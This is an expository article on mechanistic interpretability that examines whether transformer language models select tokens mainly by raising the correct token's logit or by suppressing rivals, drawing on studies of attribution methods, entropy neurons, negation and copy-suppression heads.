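# Amplification and dampening in how language models choose a token

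## How token scores are built, and what counts as raising or lowering one

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word, a fragment of a word or a symbol from a fixed vocabulary. The model first computes a score for each token, called the token's logit. A function called the softmax then turns all the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For the text "The capital of France is", a competent model assigns most of the probability to "Paris".

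A language model can rank "Paris" first because its components raise the logit of "Paris" or because they lower the logits of competitors such as "Lyon" and "London". Raising a logit relative to a stated baseline is amplification, and lowering it relative to that baseline is dampening. Which of them contributes more is an open question in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its weights and internal activity. The question is difficult partly for empirical reasons and partly because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which makes "up" and "down" ambiguous.

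### From text to logits

Almost all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that alternate between attention layers, each with several attention heads, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a way that much later work builds on. The description centres on the residual stream, a running vector at each token position, with several hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as the embedding of the token at that position, which is a vector the model has learned for that token. Every head and every MLP reads the running vector, computes something from it and adds the result back.

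A head moves information between positions. It computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, takes the weighted sum of what it reads there, and adds a transformed version of that sum to the stream at the current position. Heads in the same layer work in parallel, and their outputs add together. An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix and passes each resulting number through a non-linear function, which gives the activations of its neurons. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which the MLP scales by the neuron's activation and adds to the stream. Components can only add to the stream, so a later layer can remove what an earlier one wrote only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, apparently to free up room.

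The final vector at the last position is therefore the sum of the embedding and the attention and MLP outputs of every layer (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *How Language Models Process Negation*). The model normalises this vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The logit of "Paris" is the dot product of the "Paris" row with the normalised vector. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model used in much of this research, this step turns a vector of 768 numbers into 50,257 logits.

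If we ignore normalisation for now, every step from the components' outputs to the logits is linear, so the logit of "Paris" is the sum of one contribution from each component. A contribution is positive if the component's output points along the "Paris" row of the unembedding matrix and negative if it points against it, and nothing in the architecture favours either sign.

### Only differences matter

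Write z(t) for the logit of token t. The softmax gives it the probability

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / Σ exp(z(u)),

where the sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Now add the same constant c to every logit. The numerator grows by a factor exp(c), so does every term in the sum, and the factor cancels. The probabilities do not move at all. What they depend on is differences: the ratio of two tokens' probabilities is exp(z(t) − z(u)), whatever the other logits are.

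In this example, a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits of 2 for "Paris", 1 for "Lyon" and 0 for "London", and we change the logits in three ways.

| Change | Logits (Paris, Lyon, London) | Paris | Lyon | London | Paris minus Lyon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1 |
| Raise Paris by 2 | 4, 1, 0 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 3 |
| Lower Lyon and London by 2 | 2, −1, −2 | 93.6% | 4.7% | 1.7% | 3 |
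| Lower Lyon alone by 2 | 2, −1, 0 | 84.4% | 4.2% | 11.4% | 3 |

Raising "Paris" and lowering both of its rivals give identical probabilities, because the two sets of logits differ by a constant 2. The model's output therefore can't show which change was made. If only "Lyon" is lowered, the ratio of "Paris" to "London" stays at about 7.4 to 1, and the probability that "Lyon" loses is split between them in that proportion. "London" gains as well, although it is just as wrong as "Lyon". In a real vocabulary of fifty thousand tokens or more, suppressing one rival slightly raises the probability of all the others, so the benefit to the correct token depends on how many serious rivals there are.

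The last column holds the logit difference, which is the right token's logit minus a chosen rival's. Researchers use it very often because adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it, and because it converts directly into the ratio of the two tokens' probabilities. But it is 3 in all three altered cases. If an experiment reports only a change in the logit difference between "Paris" and "Lyon", readers can't tell whether "Paris" rose or "Lyon" fell, or what happened to "London".

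Measuring what each component inside the model writes only partly settles whether it raises or lowers a token's score, because the zero point of the logits is a convention. Adding one fixed vector to every row of the unembedding matrix shifts all the logits on a given prompt by the same amount, so the model's probabilities stay the same on every prompt. But a component that contributed +1 to the logit for "Paris" before the change may contribute −1 after it.

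### Reading and removing components

Direct logit attribution takes the output of one component, applies the final normalisation with the scale from the actual run, and multiplies the result by the unembedding matrix. This gives a number for every token in the vocabulary, which measures how much the component directly contributed to that token's logit. Yan and Jia (2025), in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, interpret these numbers in the most natural way, with zero as the baseline, so a positive value counts as promotion and a negative one as suppression.

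One can also apply the projection to a neuron's output weights, without running the model on any text. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) sorts neurons by how they affect scores across the whole vocabulary. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a coherent group of tokens and leave most others unchanged, suppression neurons lower the scores of such a group, and partition neurons split the vocabulary in two, raising the scores of one part and lowering those of the other.

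The logit lens applies the same projection to the whole residual stream partway through the model. It gives the predictions the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing, so Zhou and colleagues treat it as a way of switching off the later layers. Researchers can use it to follow a candidate token's rise and fall from layer to layer, though the readings from early layers often make little sense.

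Ablation is an intervention in which the experimenter replaces a component's output with something else, runs the rest of the model, and records how the logits change. Unlike direct logit attribution, it also captures indirect effects, so the two methods can give different results for the same component and both be correct. For example, a head may write nothing along the "Paris" row but still strongly affect the "Paris" logit, because an MLP three layers later uses the head's output to raise it.

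### Raised or lowered compared with what

The result of an ablation depends on what replaces the component's output. Zero ablation replaces it with a vector of zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with the component's average output over a reference set of prompts. Other variants use the component's output from a different prompt, either a random one or one that differs only in the detail under study.

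Setting a component's output to zero gives later layers an input they never received in training. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that researchers consider zero ablation more aggressive than mean ablation because zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later, relevant ones unfamiliar inputs, whereas the mean keeps the information the reference prompts share. In the paper's experiments, circuits needed more components to perform well under zero ablation.

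*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) measures how much the choice of replacement value affects ablation results. It distinguishes two ways a replacement can hurt a model: deletion, which removes information the component carried, and spoofing, which inserts false information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different prompt or as something unlike anything in training. To isolate deletion as far as possible, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They compare it with the usual methods on a standard task in which GPT-2 Small has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. For the median component, this replacement did 11.1% of the damage done by zero ablation and 33.0% of the damage done by mean ablation. Most of the damage that the common methods recorded on that task therefore came from the replacement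 value. These figures measure how much a component matters, not whether it raises or lowers a given token's score, but a distortion of that size could easily hide a modest effect in either direction.

The mean logit over the vocabulary is a different sort of baseline because it involves no intervention. One subtracts a component's average contribution to all tokens from its contribution to "Paris". This removes the arbitrary constant, so the trick with the unembedding matrix no longer works. But deviations from an average add up to zero, so by this measure every component that directly affects the probabilities must raise some tokens and lower others. Lowering is therefore informative only if it falls on particular tokens, such as the strongest wrong candidates.

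The choice of baseline can change whether a component counts as raising or lowering a token's score. Suppose the rest of the model supplies the logits 2, 1 and 0 from before, and one component adds 1 to "Paris", 3 to "Lyon" and 2 to "London" (again leaving normalisation aside). The totals are 3, 4 and 2, so "Lyon" wins. Measured against zero, the component raises the logit of "Paris" by 1. Measured against the vocabulary mean, which is 2, it lowers "Paris" by 1. This matches the change in probability, which falls from 66.5% without the component to 24.5% with it. Now suppose that the component adds 0, 3 and 2 on average over the reference prompts. Mean ablation replaces its output with those averages, and the probability of "Paris" drops from 24.5% to 10.7%, so by this measure the component helps "Paris" on this prompt. Each result is correct for its own baseline, so "this head suppresses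 the right answer" has no definite meaning unless the baseline is stated.

Real data can look like this too. Zhou and colleagues tested six open-weight models on pairs of prompts that differ only in a negation, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence without "not". Adding the negation moved the logit difference towards the negated prompt's right answer in at least 95% of the pairs, but that answer had a higher logit than the wrong one on only 45% to 58% of the negated prompts, depending on the model. The models therefore do much better when the logit difference is compared with the paired prompt's than when the right answer is compared only with the wrong one.

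### The final normalisation

Before the unembedding, the model rescales the final vector. The common version, LayerNorm, subtracts the average of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. A simpler variant, RMSNorm, skips the subtraction. Because the divisor depends on the whole vector, a component that makes the vector larger shrinks every other component's contribution, even if it writes in a direction that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero.

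Suppose a component adds a large vector of this kind that doubles the divisor. The logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the probabilities change from 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% to 50.6%, 30.7% and 18.6%, so "Paris" still leads, but by less. Direct logit attribution with a fixed scale still gives the component a score of about zero for every token.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, found neurons that work in this way. They searched the last MLP layer for neurons with large output weights and a nearly uniform effect on the logits, which the softmax cancels. Training normally penalises large weights, so neurons that keep them despite this must be useful in some other way. In GPT-2 Small, these "entropy neurons" write almost entirely into about a dozen directions, out of 768, that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. The researchers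 then set each neuron to its average activation twice, once letting the normalisation's divisor change in response and once holding it fixed. For randomly chosen neurons, the two results hardly differed. For the entropy neurons, holding the divisor fixed removed about 80% of the effect in GPT-2, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, and about 40% in Pythia and Gemma.

Later work confirmed the mechanism by removing the normalisation. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) replaced the division in GPT-2 models with division by a fixed number, one layer at a time, and retrained the models briefly after each step. Performance fell only slightly. In GPT-2 Medium, the three strongest entropy neurons no longer had a measurable effect, and the model became overconfident, though probably not for that reason alone.

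In the same work, Baroni and colleagues compared direct logit attribution with the true direct effect of every attention head in the ordinary GPT-2 Small. They calculated the true effect by subtracting the head's output from the final vector and normalising again. The average discrepancy was 49% of the average size of the effect, while in the model without LayerNorm it was exactly zero. That is a large error for a method on which so many claims about promotion and suppression rest. The figure may overstate the problem for questions about which token wins, because they measured the error only on the correct token's logit, and an error shared by all tokens would cancel in the softmax.

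### Kinds of dampening, kinds of competition

Rescaling the logits hardly changes their order, so not all dampening belongs in one category. Rival suppression lowers the score of a particular wrong candidate, which helps the right one win, as when lowering "Lyon" puts "Paris" ahead. Confidence dampening lowers the score of the leading candidate, which flattens the distribution but may not change the winner.

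Entropy neurons are the clearest instance of confidence dampening. Stolfo and colleagues describe one in GPT-2 Small that acts as a hedge, making the model's correct predictions slightly worse but limiting the penalty for its confident mistakes. On repeated text, where the model is unusually sure of the next token, holding that neuron down to its ordinary level cut the entropy of the predictions (how spread out they are) by up to 70%. The researchers also found neurons that regulate confidence by writing directly to the logits, raising or lowering each token according to how common it is. One of them, in Pythia 410M, lowers common tokens and raises rare ones. Direct logit attribution would show this neuron lowering many wrong tokens, but its effect is not specific to any competitor of the right answer.

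The two kinds of lowering can overlap. When the leading candidate is wrong, lowering it far enough makes another token win, and the same act then counts as rival suppression. Some negative contributions belong to neither kind. For example, a component may lower a logit as a by-product of clearing out what an earlier layer wrote, which Elhage and colleagues suspected some components do.

Competition needs a similar distinction. All tokens compete in the softmax because their probabilities add up to one. When the logit for "Paris" rose by 2 in the table, the probability of "Lyon" fell from 24.5% to 4.7% although its own logit did not change. A drop in a rival's probability is therefore no evidence that the model suppressed it. Explicit competition is a stronger claim, that one pathway supports one candidate and directly lowers another. Partition neurons have roughly this form, but they separate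 broad groups, such as tokens that begin with a space and tokens that do not, rather than two candidate answers to a question. Attribution graphs, which map the direct effects of a model's internal features on one another and on the logits for a single prompt, contain negative edges that look like explicit competition, though these edges need careful interpretation. Arithmetic and code may call for explicit competition between candidates, since a near miss there is simply wrong, but this hypothesis has little direct evidence so far.

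Researchers' findings point towards three positions on how the right token wins. The first is that models choose mainly by amplification, so that the right token's logit rises and its rivals lose probability only through the softmax. The second is that much of the right token's advantage comes from lowering other tokens' logits, and that an account based on promotion alone leaves out components without which the wrong token would often win. The third, which Yan and Jia defend for questions with several correct answers, is that the model first promotes all the plausible candidates and then suppresses the ones it should not give.

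## The case that models choose mainly by promoting the right answer

Suppose a model has to rank "Paris" above fifty thousand other tokens. Raising the logit of "Paris" improves its odds against all of them, and the components that raise it can do so without information about which wrong tokens are serious rivals. Lowering "Lyon" helps only against "Lyon". Training should therefore favour promotion when the prompt contains positive evidence for the right answer. The strongest version of this view also claims that researchers looking inside models find mostly upward pushes deciding the outcome. On this account, models raise wrong candidates too, but the right token wins because they raise it the most. Lowering is said to mainly take probability from other tokens or adjust confidence, and seldom to change which token wins.

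### MLP outputs as sums of small updates

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, gave the view its original form. Feed-forward layers are another name for MLPs. With x for the running vector, an MLP computes

MLP(x) = Σ mᵢ vᵢ, where mᵢ = f(x · kᵢ).

Here kᵢ is the vector of input weights of neuron i, f is the non-linear function, mᵢ is the neuron's activation and vᵢ is its fixed output vector. Geva and colleagues call each term mᵢvᵢ a sub-update. If e(w) is the row of the unembedding matrix for token w, the sub-update adds e(w) · mᵢvᵢ to the score of w. The product e(w) · vᵢ depends only on the weights and ranks the whole vocabulary for that neuron. The activation depends on the text and is the same for every candidate token.

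Graduate students tested whether these rankings are meaningful by looking for patterns shared by at least four of the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each output vector in a sample. In a 12-layer GPT-2, they matched 37% of the tokens to a concept, such as food and drink, compared with 16% for random vectors. In WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, the figures were 55% and 23%.

Geva and colleagues then examined where the top-ranked token changes. They ran WikiLM and a 24-layer GPT-2 on 2,000 held-out examples and read the provisional ranking of tokens before and after each MLP. An MLP sometimes moves the model's eventual prediction into first place, where it stays. At other points, the first-place token drops below other tokens, and the researchers used the largest such drop in each example. In both cases, they selected the ten sub-updates with the greatest magnitude in that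 layer and recorded the scores these gave to the token that rose or fell.

| Model | Token | Highest score | Mean score | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Rises to first place | 8.5 | 1.3 | −4.9 |
| GPT-2 | Falls from first place | 4.0 | 0.1 | −3.6 |
| WikiLM | Rises to first place | 1.2 | below 0.01 | −0.8 |
| WikiLM | Falls from first place | 0.5 | −0.01 | −0.5 |

When a leading candidate falls in GPT-2's ranking, the mean effect of MLP sub-updates on its score is slightly positive, because increases and decreases of similar size nearly cancel. The mean should be clearly negative if MLPs removed candidates by lowering their scores. Geva and colleagues infer that MLPs don't eliminate candidates directly, and that a few strong sub-updates push the top tokens into place.

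For GPT-2, this is reasonable evidence about the ten sub-updates. It is weaker for WikiLM, where the means are close to zero in both cases and the contrast depends on the extreme scores. By the paper's measure of magnitude, the ten typically make up about 5% of the layer's total. Ten random sub-updates averaged only 0.01 for GPT-2's rising tokens, but a layer has 4,096 sub-updates. At that rate, the rest would add about 40 to the score, compared with 13 from the dominant ten. For falling tokens, the paper reports the random mean only as below 0.01, so the rest could still add up to a large total, possibly a negative one. Measuring scores against zero also misses any sub-update that hurts the leading token by raising its rivals more.

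The pattern also breaks down in the last two layers of GPT-2 and the last three of WikiLM, where some dominant sub-updates push the leading candidate down hard. Geva and colleagues traced the extreme scores to fewer than 2% of the output vectors, which are active mostly when the text is very short or the next token is easy to predict. Some of these vectors promote rare tokens in the upper layers, and the researchers suggest that they leave the order of the top tokens unchanged, which would make them a case of confidence dampening. But the test of rising tokens left out the last layer, and in a separate count about a third of GPT-2's predictions needed every layer to reach their final form. The suppression neurons later found in GPT-2 models are another exception.

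In the same paper, researchers used promotion to make GPT-2's text less toxic. They picked ten output vectors whose top tokens included words such as "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at a high value while GPT-2 continued prompts known to elicit toxic text. The share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%. Banning a list of words outright, a direct form of suppression, only reduced it to 46.9%. Fixing the activations also made GPT-2 somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. The experiment doesn't establish that GPT-2 avoids toxic words this way without intervention. The ten vectors may also lower the scores of toxic words, since the researchers chose them by their highest-scoring tokens.

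### Weak cues that meet on one answer

That analysis left out attention heads, which play a large part when a model recalls a fact. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, studied heads and MLPs together on prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They wrote 106 prompts covering ten relations, such as an athlete's sport or a country's capital, and worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b, an open model from 2023. They also extended direct logit attribution to split a head's contribution by the tokens it attends to, so the contribution from "Colosseum" can be measured separately from the contribution from "country".

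Some attention heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of tokens associated with it, even if the question asks for something else. For example, one head raises "basketball" after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads attend to the relation and raise many answers of the right type, largely regardless of the subject. Mixed heads do both, and the MLPs at the last position also raise many answers of the right type. Chughtai and colleagues call a mechanism additive when several components each raise the right answer's logit relative to the vocabulary mean, but otherwise raise clearly different sets of tokens. Their sum must also support the right answer more reliably than any one component does alone, though no single component has to rank it first.

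A small example with invented numbers has two cues and three candidates.

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added by the cue "Colosseum" | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Added by the cue "country" | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Probability from "Colosseum" alone | 25.9% | 70.5% | 3.5% |
| Probability from "country" alone | 25.9% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Probability from both | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |

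"Italy" comes second on each cue but has the highest sum, and neither cue subtracts from any candidate's logit. If the model had three components of each kind, the sums would be 12, 9 and 9, and "Italy" would get 90.9% of the probability. Chughtai and colleagues suggest that this is why models can raise wrong answers and still choose the right one. The softmax exaggerates differences between logits, so a wrong token with a high logit gets little probability as long as the right token's logit is well above it. A circuit for adding numbers that combines the answer's rough size with its last digit has a similar form.

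One mixed head in Pythia-2.8b behaves much like the example. On "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it raises "basketball" by 0.40 and "football" by 0.35 based on the name. Based on the words of the relation, it raises "games" by 1.08 and "basketball" by 1.03. In total, it raises "basketball" by 1.43 and "games" by 1.35. The model's final rankings also look like the result of addition with little correction afterwards. For the Colosseum prompt, "Italy" comes first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third.

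All four mechanisms contribute to the right answer's logit. Subject heads supply 18% of it, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLPs 30%. For eight of the relations, Chughtai and colleagues also cut the direct path from each group to the logits, one group at a time. The model's prediction error rose in all 32 cases, and by at least two thirds in 30 of them.

However, the researchers calculated those shares after leaving out what they call "several negatively suppressive components". The percentages therefore describe how the positive contributions divide up and don't measure the size of the negative ones. The definition of additivity allows for suppression too, since a model could meet every condition while other components lowered the scores of "Rome" and "Spain". The measurements also depend on direct logit attribution, which had large errors when Baroni and colleagues checked it in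 GPT-2 Small.

The cues may be less independent in larger models. In the larger Pythia-6.9b, relation heads often favoured the right answer even though they read only the words of the relation. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that earlier heads had already copied facts about the subject to those words. When they blocked attention from the relation to the subject, the head they were studying instead raised much the same set of sports for every athlete. This is still promotion, but less like the simple sum of separate cues in the table.

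### Negation as a hard test

It isn't obvious how a model could handle "not" by addition. The word carries no information about which animal to name, so a model can't complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" by adding what "not" promotes to what "amphibian" promotes. It seems easier to promote animals in general and then suppress the amphibians. Researchers had already found attention heads that make the tokens they attend to less likely, which is called copy suppression, so the parts for such a mechanism exist.

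Zhou and colleagues compared this suppression hypothesis with a construction hypothesis. Under the construction hypothesis, the model first represents "not an amphibian" as a separate concept, which then promotes answers such as "dog". They wrote 162 questions in four phrasings each, which gave 648 pairs of negated and affirmative prompts, and traced the computation in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

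First, in the early layers, attention heads copy information about "not" to the position of the negated phrase. By the fourth layer, a linear classifier that reads that position can distinguish negated prompts from affirmative ones almost perfectly.

The researchers used two interventions to find which attention layers carry the result to the last position, where the model predicts the answer. In path patching, they took the attention outputs at that position from the affirmative prompt, inserted them into the run on the negated prompt, and counted how often the model's preference switched to the wrong answer. In the second intervention, which they call Attention Sink, they let the last token attend only to itself and to the first token, which holds no information about the question. Those two tokens already receive 64% to 80% of the last token's attention, so this should disrupt the models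 less than cruder ablations. Both interventions pointed to the middle layers, around layer 14 of 32 in Llama.

Zhou and colleagues then projected the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 onto the vocabulary and had another language model, gpt-oss-120b, label the ten most-raised tokens in each layer. In more than 80% of the examples, it found tokens related to "not Y" in at least one layer, such as "solid" for "not gas" and "inland" for "not located near the ocean". In more than 30%, it found tokens related to Y among the most-lowered ones, such as "Europeans" where the question excluded Europe. Both counts peaked at layer 14 in Llama. The researchers conclude that the models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction, which would mean that even "not" works largely by promoting tokens that fit.

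The models' mistakes also fit the promotion view. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of them to attention in middle and late layers that raises words associated with the negated concept, so "amphibian" brings up "frog" whether or not "not" comes before it. When they applied Attention Sink to every layer from a chosen one onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points across the six models they tested, including from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral. These are best-case figures, because they report the most accurate layer for each model. Accuracy here also compares only two logits, so some of the gain could come from removing heads that had lowered the right answer's logit. Even so, removing heads improved accuracy without any added suppression of the wrong answer.

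### Counting what a model lowers

Much of the argument for construction rests on the contrast between 80% and 30%, but the two counts are not directly comparable, because an annotator can only count tokens that make sense. Zhou and colleagues later inspected features in Llama's MLPs and found that the most-raised tokens were related to concepts, while the most-lowered ones were mostly uninterpretable. Suppose a component lowers "frog" by 2 and twenty rare word fragments by 3. The ten most-lowered tokens are then all fragments, and the annotator finds nothing to count. But the fragments had no chance of being chosen, so only the lowering of "frog" could affect the answer.

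Many more tokens can also count as "not Y" than as Y. The annotator's instructions allowed antonyms, incompatible properties and anything that strongly implies "not Y", and included a worked example that counted "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". One match among ten tokens from each of nine layers was enough, so some of the 80% is probably due to chance. Running the annotator on mismatched prompts and outputs would show how much. Chance can't explain all of it, though, because the matches peak in the same layers that the interventions identified.

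Zhou and colleagues take the uninterpretable lists as agreeing with their finding that construction is stronger than suppression. But these lists are weak evidence for either side, because a component that lowers one or two candidates would also leave an unreadable list. They would be good evidence for the finding if suppression always worked on whole concepts, since the method detected that kind of suppression where it occurred, as with Europe.

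Zhou and colleagues chose which MLP features to inspect by their effect on the logit difference, which doesn't show whether a feature raised the score of "dog" or lowered the score of "frog". It would be more informative to measure the two scores separately, as Geva and colleagues did when they recorded the scores of particular tokens.

Another approach is to change components and see whether the answer changes. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, did this mainly in Gemma 3-12B, with questions such as "What is not the capital of Spain?". They found that negation weakens heads that retrieve "Madrid", strengthens heads that promote the whole category of answers, and activates MLP neurons that promote a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". They then tested cases in which the model had wrongly repeated its original answer. Removing what the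 selected heads still drew from words such as "Spain" left 94.9% of these wrong answers unchanged. Doubling the effect of negation on the selected neurons left 58.6% unchanged, and doing both left 57.6%.

This favours promotion, with some reservations. The two interventions differ in strength, because the first can only remove what little the heads still contribute, while the second adds a push. The researchers also selected the neurons for their effect on the gap between the two answers, so lowering "Madrid" could account for part of the result. A separate test does show that the neurons promote the chosen alternative. When Yoon and colleagues reset the neurons to the activity they have without negation, the model's preference for that alternative over other candidates of the same type weakened.

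In this account, suppression is partly a reduction in promotion. When the model handled the negation correctly, the share of one head's attention on words such as "Spain" fell from 36.3% to 8.6%, so the head raised "Madrid" less than it did for the affirmative prompt. This is dampening relative to that prompt, but the head may still be promoting "Madrid". In failed cases the share fell only to 17.2%, so Yoon and colleagues attribute many failures to a correction that is too weak, whereas Zhou and colleagues attribute them to a competing mechanism in later layers. The difference in attention between successes and failures may not hold generally. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examined instructions not to use a given word and found that attention, averaged over heads, was nearly identical in successes and failures, though an average could hide a difference in a few heads.

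The neurons that Yoon and colleagues found tend to promote similar candidates within a category, whatever the original answer was. If the model's usual favourite is "Paris", this works when the question asks what is not the capital of Spain, but when it asks what is not the capital of France, the neurons promote the answer the model should avoid. Gemma 3-12B changed its answer under negation in 53.2% of cases when the original answer differed from its usual favourite, but in only 34.2% when the two were the same. A mechanism that reliably lowered the excluded answer would work about equally well in both cases.

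## The case that lowering other tokens does much of the work

Promotion is a poor way to choose between two candidates when the same evidence supports both. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", a component that raises names from the sentence raises "Mary" and "John" alike, so making it stronger doesn't separate them. According to the suppression account, this problem arises constantly because much of a model's processing is copying and association, which raise wrong tokens along with right ones, so models also need components that lower the wrong ones. Researchers have found many attention heads and neurons that lower tokens, often close to the output, but it is less clear how often these components change which token the model chooses.

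### A circuit for choosing between two names

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like this one, where the right answer is "Mary". Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. To find the heads responsible, they ran the model on matching sentences with three unrelated names, copied one head's output from that run into the original run along selected paths, and measured how much the logit difference changed. They found a circuit of 26 heads.

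The circuit starts at the second "John". Two duplicate-token heads attend from there to the first "John" and write its position into the residual stream. Two induction heads, which normally continue repeated text, supply similar information by attending to the word after the first "John".

Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) then carry this information to the last position, where the model makes its prediction. They place about half of their attention on the second "John", and their output changes the queries of later heads so that those heads attend less to "John". This output encodes both the name and the position of the first "John", but the position has a larger effect.

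The later heads are three name movers, which attend to names in the sentence and raise the logits of those names. On average, 59% of their attention goes to "Mary". Wang and colleagues checked that these heads copy names by calculating what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five tokens raised most in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

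Two negative heads in the last two layers, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to names but lower their logits. In the same kind of test, the name was among the five most-lowered tokens in 98% of cases, compared with 12% for an average head. When the researchers replaced these heads' direct contribution to the logits, the model's preference for "Mary", the right answer on this task, grew.

### Redirecting attention and lowering a logit

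S-inhibition heads reduce attention to "John" rather than lowering its logit directly. Suppose a name mover head raises each name's logit by five times the attention it pays to that name. Without S-inhibition, it pays 0.4 of its attention to each name and adds 2 to each logit, so it favors neither. With S-inhibition, it pays 0.6 to "Mary" and 0.1 to "John", so it adds 3 and 0.5. The logit difference is now 2.5, of which 1 comes from raising "Mary" more and 1.5 from raising "John" less.

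No component in this example makes a negative contribution to any logit, so direct logit attribution would show only promotion, even though the outcome depends entirely on the inhibition. In the real circuit, the method identifies the negative heads as suppressors, but the name they lower wins anyway. Counting positive and negative contributions can therefore either understate or overstate the role of suppression in the outcome.

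Whether S-inhibition lowers "John" depends on the baseline. Compared with a run in which the S-inhibition heads are inactive, the name movers give "John" less support, so the effect is rival suppression. But their contribution to "John" may still be above zero. Yoon and colleagues described the same effect under negation, when a head that retrieves "Madrid" attended less to "Spain". This indirect effect is easy to mistake for direct suppression of the logit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces a GPT-5 description of the S-inhibition heads as finding the subject's name and suppressing "its logit at the final position". The heads do act at the final position, but they change attention there.

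Neurons can also reduce what a head contributes. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes neurons in GPT-2 Medium that push a head's attention towards the first token of the text. For the median head, attending to that token produces an output about 19 times smaller than attending to an average token, so the head contributes very little. When the researchers removed one such neuron's contribution to a head in the next layer, the head attended less to the first token and its output grew. This mechanism, too, doesn't lower any token's logit directly, and whether it helps the right token depends on what the head would have promoted.

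Wang and colleagues tested how much the model's choice of name depends on detecting the repetition. They inserted a sentence before the clause in which John hands something over. When this sentence mentioned the right name again, for example by saying that Mary had a good day, both names were repeated. The average logit difference then fell from 3.55 to 1.23, and the model preferred "John" in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the difference was almost unchanged at 3.64. Much of the model's preference for the right name on this task therefore seems to come from inhibiting the rival.

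The task favours that conclusion, though. Either name could plausibly be the recipient, so the model has to use the names' roles in the sentence, and repetition is the easiest clue to those roles. Even with both names repeated, GPT-2 Small still gave "Mary" the higher probability in more than three quarters of cases, and the researchers don't fully understand why the altered sentences affect the model as they do. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 Medium, they again found a small set of heads that directly influenced the logits, but some of those heads didn't attend to the two names.

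### Copy suppression

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative heads hedge, which would limit the penalty when the model is confident and wrong. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied one of them, head 10.7, on ordinary web text. They concluded that the head mainly carries out a simple algorithm, which they illustrate with the text "All's fair in love and":

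1. Earlier components predict "love", a token that has already occurred in the text.
2. The head attends from "and" back to "love", because "love" is what the model is about to predict.
3. The head lowers the logit of "love", which increases the probability of "war".

The weights support the last two steps. McDougall and colleagues calculated how strongly the head would attend to each token in the vocabulary if the model were predicting a given token. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the head would attend most strongly to the predicted token itself. They also calculated what the head writes when it attends to a single token. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the attended token was among the ten that the head lowered most. On real text, this happened in 78.24% of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token.

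To measure how much of the head's behaviour the algorithm covers, the researchers removed everything else the head does. They kept its output only from the 5% of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and from that output they kept only the part that lowers the attended token. They then compared the model's predictions with the originals, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The share of the effect explained is

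1 − D(copy suppression only) / D(head removed),

where each D is an average divergence from the original predictions, and "head removed" means that the head's direct contribution is replaced by its average. The result was 76.9%. In the 1% of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, it was 88.1%. Restricting only which tokens the head reads from preserved 95.2% of the effect, while restricting only what it writes preserved 81.1%, so most of the unexplained behaviour lies in what the head writes.

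The 76.9% measures how well the algorithm reproduces the head's influence on the probabilities, whether helpful or harmful, not how often lowering a rival leads the model to choose the right token. To study cases where the head helps, McDougall and colleagues took predictions that got worse when it was removed and sampled from the 5% where it had the greatest effect. About 80% of the sample met their criteria for copy suppression. In one example, the text "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess" continues with "passwords", and the head lowers "Adobe". This is rival suppression, because the head lowers a specific wrong token that was a serious candidate.

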